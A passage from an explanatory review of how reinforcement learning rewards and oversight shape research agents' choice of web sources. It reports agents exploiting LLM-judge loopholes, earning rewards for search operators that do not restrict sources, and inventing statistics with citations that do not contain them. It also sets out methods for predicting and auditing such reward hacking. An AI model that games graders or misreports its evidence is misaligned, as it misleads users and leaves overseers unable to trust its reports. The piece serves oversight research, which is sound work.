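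Shao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with these criteria raised the agent's average score on four sets of research tasks from 53.9 to 65.6. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of the changing criteria from those of the citation reward described earlier, which depends on support and relevance. It also doesn't test source reliability. In *DeepStress*, false pages often misled the trained agent.

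Changing the criteria helps against habits that the rubric writer notices. But the writer relies on web search and the agent's own research, so a popular error could become a criterion for a good answer. Training also drops criteria that give every rollout the same score, so it would drop a new criterion about source quality if every rollout relied on poor sources. The agent may then get no credit when it first finds a better source, unless the writer adds the criterion again.

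### Rewarding restricted searches

In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to get better sources at the query stage. Their agent, WebFilter, can use search operators such as "site:", which limits results to one website, and "after:", which excludes older pages. Its instructions tell it to favour trusted domains, with wikipedia.org and gov.cn (Chinese government sites) as examples.

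The main part of the reward is

0.4·z + 0.2·u + 0.4·F1

where z is 1 if a judge accepts the answer, u is 1 if the judge thinks the operators helped, and F1 measures word overlap with the key. If this comes to zero, the agent still gets 0.1 for using any operator in any query. With the operator reward, more than 75% of queries contained an operator, compared with less than 10% without it.

GRPO can greatly amplify the 0.1 that a failed rollout earns for using an operator. If all eight rollouts fail and two of them used an operator, the rewards are two 0.1s and six zeros. After normalisation, those two rollouts get +1.73, the same as if they had been right and the other six wrong. This may help explain why operators became so common. The operators that count include "AND" and the minus sign, so an agent can also earn the 0.1 without restricting its sources.

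A judge accepted slightly more of the agent's answers than of DeepResearcher's, by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points on each of six question sets. Each set had at most 512 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance. Dai and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers but not the credibility of the pages. Most of the question sets draw their answers from Wikipedia, so restricting a search to Wikipedia could raise the score even if Wikipedia were no more reliable than other sites.

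In one example, WebFilter adds "site:imdb.com" to a query about film release dates, which is sensible for that subject. But an agent that always limited its searches to well-known sites would be choosing sources by reputation, and would miss a birth register on an obscure county website.

### Trying to prove the answer wrong

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent to challenge the first. A Searcher proposes candidate answers, and separate copies of a Falsifier look for evidence against them. Each Falsifier reports whether to reject its candidate, which parts of the question the candidate fails to satisfy, and what to search for next. In one example, the Searcher settled on Alibaba. The Falsifier found that the company's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date didn't fit the question, and the Searcher switched to VNET, the right answer.

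Training rewards the Searcher for the right final answer, for each intermediate fact it finds, and for steps that a judge rates as useful. Adding an untrained Falsifier raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 51.8 to 55.5. More than half of that gain came from WideSearch, which tests how much information an agent can collect more than how well it rejects wrong candidates. After training, the average rose to 64.7. A version without the Falsifier scored 52.8, and one with the Falsifier but without reinforcement learning scored 60.5.

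*FALCA* therefore rewards caution about the answer, which can indirectly improve the choice of sources. If the Searcher proposed New Orleans as Britney Spears's birthplace, the Falsifier might find the register from McComb. But it could also use a false page to reject a true answer. Both agents build on the same model and share the same search tools, so they may rely on the same bad pages. The judge does consider whether a step found reliable evidence, but it is another language model and may go by appearances. The whole search still counts as a success only if its answer matches the answer key.

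### A bonus for reputable sites

The simplest way to reward better sources would be to give a small bonus for citing sites on an approved list. Suppose the list includes the famous magazine from earlier, which gets a third of its dates and places wrong, but leaves out the county birth register, which is right 95% of the time. To be careful, the developers give the bonus only when the answer is right. In each group, four rollouts follow the magazine and four follow the register, and the two sources' errors are independent.

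| Which source is right | Share of questions | Advantage for following the magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63% | +1 |
| Only the register | 32% | −1 |
| Only the magazine | 3% | +1 |
| Neither | 2% | 0 |

When both sources are right, the rollouts differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into a full +1 or −1. Training therefore favours the magazine on about two thirds of the questions and the register on about one third. In this simplified calculation, the size of the bonus doesn't matter, so the agent would learn to prefer the less reliable source even with a bonus of 0.01.

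Without that division, the average reward would be (2/3)(1 + b) for the magazine, where b is the bonus, and 0.95 for the register. The agent would prefer the register unless b were more than about 0.43. Developers can therefore limit the damage by changing how they calculate advantages, as *EchoSpec* does for its penalty.

A better list would score each site, subject by subject, on how often independent checks had found its statements true. This would reward reliability more directly, but the scores would still apply to whole sites. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users can publish on many of the sites that agents cite most, so an agent could still earn the bonus by citing a false post on a high-scoring site.

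## How can people oversee an agent's choice of sources?

No reward tested so far directly measures how reliable sources are, so people need other ways to notice when an agent chooses poor sources. They can test the grader before training, monitor the agent's choices during training, test the agent before release, and review its searches once it is in use.

### Before training: which weakness will the agent find?

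An LLM judge may have many weaknesses, but a model in training exploits only some of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicts which one comes first from two things that developers can measure in advance:

exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses in one training step, p is the share of the model's responses that show a particular bad pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the pattern earns a reward at the start of training.

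Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 90% of reports that cite an invented textbook and 50% of reports padded with irrelevant links. Before training, the agent invents a textbook in 1% of its reports and pads 10% of them. With 256 reports per step, the judge wrongly accepts an average of 2.3 reports with invented textbooks and 12.8 padded reports. The agent should therefore learn to pad first, even though the judge is worse at catching invented textbooks.

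The experimenters tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to solve math problems with GRPO and an LLM judge. They chose 14 patterns that contain no real answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included the patterns at different rates. They then ran the GRPO training 36 times, using seven judges.

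In all 12 runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been right in 6 of these runs, and predictions based only on the model's habits in 2. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

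All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where GRPO gives each rewarded response a larger advantage. This could matter for search agents, whose developers often choose hard questions. Fixing one weakness may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the experimenters blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first, and it began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

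Exposure describes the model at the start of training, so it can't predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of four runs with only two planted patterns each, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training. Developers also have to think of the patterns themselves, and none of the 14 involved citations. They could fairly easily add irrelevant links and invented references to the list. An excessive preference for famous publishers would be harder to test for, because many citations to those publishers are sound.

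### During training: a log of source choices

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To track how an agent's choice of sources changes, they could give every checkpoint the same questions and the same frozen collection of pages, and record which pages it finds, opens, relies on and cites. The software around the agent can record the searches, opened pages and citations because it already handles them. Reliance is harder to record, but developers could change a fact on a page and see whether the agent's answer changes too.

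If people had checked the sources' accuracy beforehand, they could use the log to count how often the agent used reliable ones. The numbers below are invented.

| Share of pages from reliable sources | Before training | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opened | 58% | 51% | 44% |
| Believed | 62% | 53% | 45% |
| Cited | 64% | 65% | 66% |

This agent's queries return the same mix of pages throughout, but it increasingly opens the unreliable ones and accepts their claims. Its citations look slightly better over time because it takes answers from one page and cites another. Someone who examined only the citations would think its choice of sources was improving. The training score would not reveal the problem either if the unreliable pages agreed with the answer key. A fall in the top row would point to a change in the agent's queries.

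With 400 opened pages, a share near 50% has a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points, so a 3-point fall could be chance, but the 14-point fall in the table is clear. Measures of concentration don't show whether the sources are right, so they can't replace the accuracy checks.

No developer appears to publish such a log. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) comes closest. The team built an automated auditor that looks for reward hacking in rollouts, and accepts a new version of it only if it catches at least 95% of known cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal rollouts. The team also publishes curves of tool use by training step. These helped it notice that the agent often searched too much, so it added a penalty for repetitive, unproductive searches. The training software stores search results and downloaded pages, which would provide much of the material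 for a source log, but the published curves count tool calls without breaking them down by site.

*KARL* (2026) compares a search agent before and after reinforcement learning. It measures how long the searches were, how varied the queries were and how much of the relevant material the agent found. A comparison that also measured how reliable the pages were would be more useful for overseeing an agent's choice of sources.

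### Before release: human testers and reputation scores

People who try out an agent can notice a bad habit that no automatic test measures. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, reports that human testers found early agents consistently chose content farms designed to rank highly in search engines over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts and says this helped, but gives no figures.

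Anthropic also used an LLM judge with a rubric to check whether the agent had preferred primary sources to weaker secondary ones, but it credits the human testers with noticing the content farms. Its account is not evidence about reinforcement learning, because developers steered the system with prompts. The agents' preference for content farms could have come from the models' training, the prompts or the order of the search results.

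The developers began with about 20 test questions, which is enough to notice a habit that shows up in half of an agent's answers. If a habit affects one answer in 20, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 answers will show it (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Testers also have to recognise poor sources. They would probably spot a content farm, but might not object to the famous magazine with its unchecked dates. Stress tests with planted false pages can catch some of the errors testers would miss.

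Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, automated the assessment of sources in finished reports. An LLM judge gives every cited domain an authority score from 1 to 10. Government agencies and leading universities get 9 or 10, established news organisations 7 or 8, general commercial sites 4 to 6, and social media and unverified blogs 1 to 3. The report's score is the average

DA = (1/n) · Σ S_d / 10

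where n is the number of different domains and S_d is the score of domain d.

This measures reputation, not reliability. A specialist's careful personal blog may get no more than 3, although Anthropic's testers wanted the agents to use sources like it. The famous magazine would probably get 7 or 8. The formula also counts each domain once, however many claims depend on it. A report could take 30 claims from a poor blog that scores 2, cite four government sites that score 9 once each, and still get (2 + 4 × 9) / 50 = 0.76.

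Citation checks can easily miss an error on a reputable site. Ben Avraham and colleagues collected 15 false claims and web pages that support them. One claim, that cracking your knuckles increases the risk of arthritis, is supported by a page at a National Institutes of Health address, and a government health agency belongs in the highest authority band. When the researchers mixed these false claims into batches of true ones, the citation measure from *DeepResearch Bench* stayed near 100% regardless of how many claims were false.

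*DREAM* has a separate factuality score, which did fall as the number of false claims rose. To calculate it, the software searches for evidence for and against each claim, whatever the report cites. It uses neutral queries such as "current inflation rate" so that the wording doesn't favour the claim. But the score leaves out claims that the judge can't verify, and the judge could still accept a popular error if the search finds only pages that repeat it.

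In a comparison of three open systems, LangChain's Open Deep Research had the highest authority score (85 out of 100) and the lowest factuality score (45). The other two systems rarely cited anything, and a system that cites nothing scores 0 for authority, so this result doesn't show that reputable sources lead to more errors. The scores of such systems can also depend heavily on which model judges them. On one question set, the authority score of Smolagents' research agent rose from 9 to 61 when the judge was changed, while LangChain's hardly moved.

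### In use: which agent made the mistake?

After an agent is released, users' complaints may not show what went wrong. When users told Anthropic that its agents missed obvious information, the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor sources or broken tools. They began recording the agents' steps, which let them find the causes. To protect privacy, they monitor patterns in the agents' decisions but not the contents of individual conversations. This might reveal a general drift towards content farms, but it probably wouldn't reveal that an agent left out a page contradicting one of its reports.

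Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch and colleagues traced citation errors through three open systems. In these systems, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes and a main agent assembles the report. One system also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

When the citations for a sentence in the report don't support it, the tracing software first compares the sentence with the material received by the agent that wrote it. If that agent made something up, relied on uncited material or left out a necessary citation, the software attributes the error to that agent. Otherwise it goes back to the agent that supplied the material and repeats the check, until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

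The table shows how often each agent made an error in a sample of its sentences, and how many of the final report's errors the software traced to that agent. The samples come from 20 research tasks.

| System | Agent | Sentences with an error | Share of final report's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Main agent | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| MS-Agent | Main agent | 16.8% | 52.6% |
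| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | Main agent | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its main agent, yet the software traced most of the report's errors to the main agent. One reason is that some of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The software also works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if both agents made a mistake, it attributes the error only to the main agent.

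About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's main agent were missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were statements that its material did not support. TrajectoryKit uses a smaller model throughout, and 95% of its errors were unsupported statements. Its main agent often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

These figures are approximate, because the software's verdicts matched human judgments on only 76% of 50 sentences. The method tests whether agents pass on information faithfully, not whether it is true, so it records no error when every agent correctly repeats and cites a false page. It also needs a full record of what the agents sent each other, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial product that keeps this record private.

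### What only the full log reveals

A reader who has only the finished report can check much about a citation, but not how the agent chose it.

| What the reader wants to know | Citation alone | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist and support the sentence? | Yes | Yes |
| Who published the page? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent open the page? | No | Yes |
| Did it open other pages that disagreed? | No | Yes |
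| Did it pass over better pages in the results? | No | Yes |
| Did its queries favour one answer? | No | Yes |

If an agent's report cites a famous magazine for the claim that Britney Spears was born in New Orleans, people could learn only from the log that the agent also opened the birth register from McComb and left it out.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how one-sided an agent's reading can become. It scores each page from −1 (strongly against a claim) to +1 (strongly for it). If five pages score +1 and five score −1, the average is 0. An agent that opens four of the supporting pages and one opposing page reads pages that average 0.6. It could cite all five accurately and still write a misleading report.

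Researchers ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, 216 times on 36 tasks, each with a fixed set of pages. Supporting pages came first in half the runs, and opposing pages came first in the other half. After two pages, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth search, 64% of the paired runs had different queries, so the early pages also influenced what the agent looked for next.

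With a detailed log, an auditor can estimate what the full set of pages would have supported. Xiao and colleagues first predict every page's score, then correct the average prediction using the pages that the agent opened:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) · Σ (Y_t − m_t) / (N · p_t · s_t)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for all N pages, and K is the maximum number of pages the agent can open. Y_t is the actual score of the page opened at step t, and m_t is its predicted score. p_t is the probability that the agent would choose that page, and s_t is the probability that it would search for that long. A page that the agent was unlikely to open counts for more because it represents similar pages that the agent skipped. This estimate can vary widely with so few pages, so the final estimate is halfway between it and m̄.

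For Open Deep Research, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.24, so the log added little. The log helped more on a set of medical reviews, where the error was 0.26 for the predictions alone, 0.17 for a plain average of the opened pages and 0.16 for a version of the combined method. The method also needs a fixed set of pages, which the open web doesn't provide. These tests counted every page equally, so several copies of a false claim would outweigh one original record. An auditor could give copies less weight.

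Companies may not disclose everything their agents read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* examined conversations from March and April 2025 and found that 7% of the citations given by OpenAI's GPT-4o models led to pages missing from the models' own search logs. Either the logs were incomplete or the models had cited those pages from memory. The paper recommends that all companies record every retrieved page and every citation in a standard format, which existing monitoring tools can do.

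Few readers would work through a log of a hundred searches, however. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log is not enough, and that agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and make contradictions visible. A report on Britney Spears would then show the register beside the magazine. Readers would get some of the benefit of the debates proposed for WebGPT, in which a second model looks for opposing evidence. But if the agent that wrote the report also chose which contradictions to show, it could leave out the register again. A separate program would have to look for contradictions in the log.
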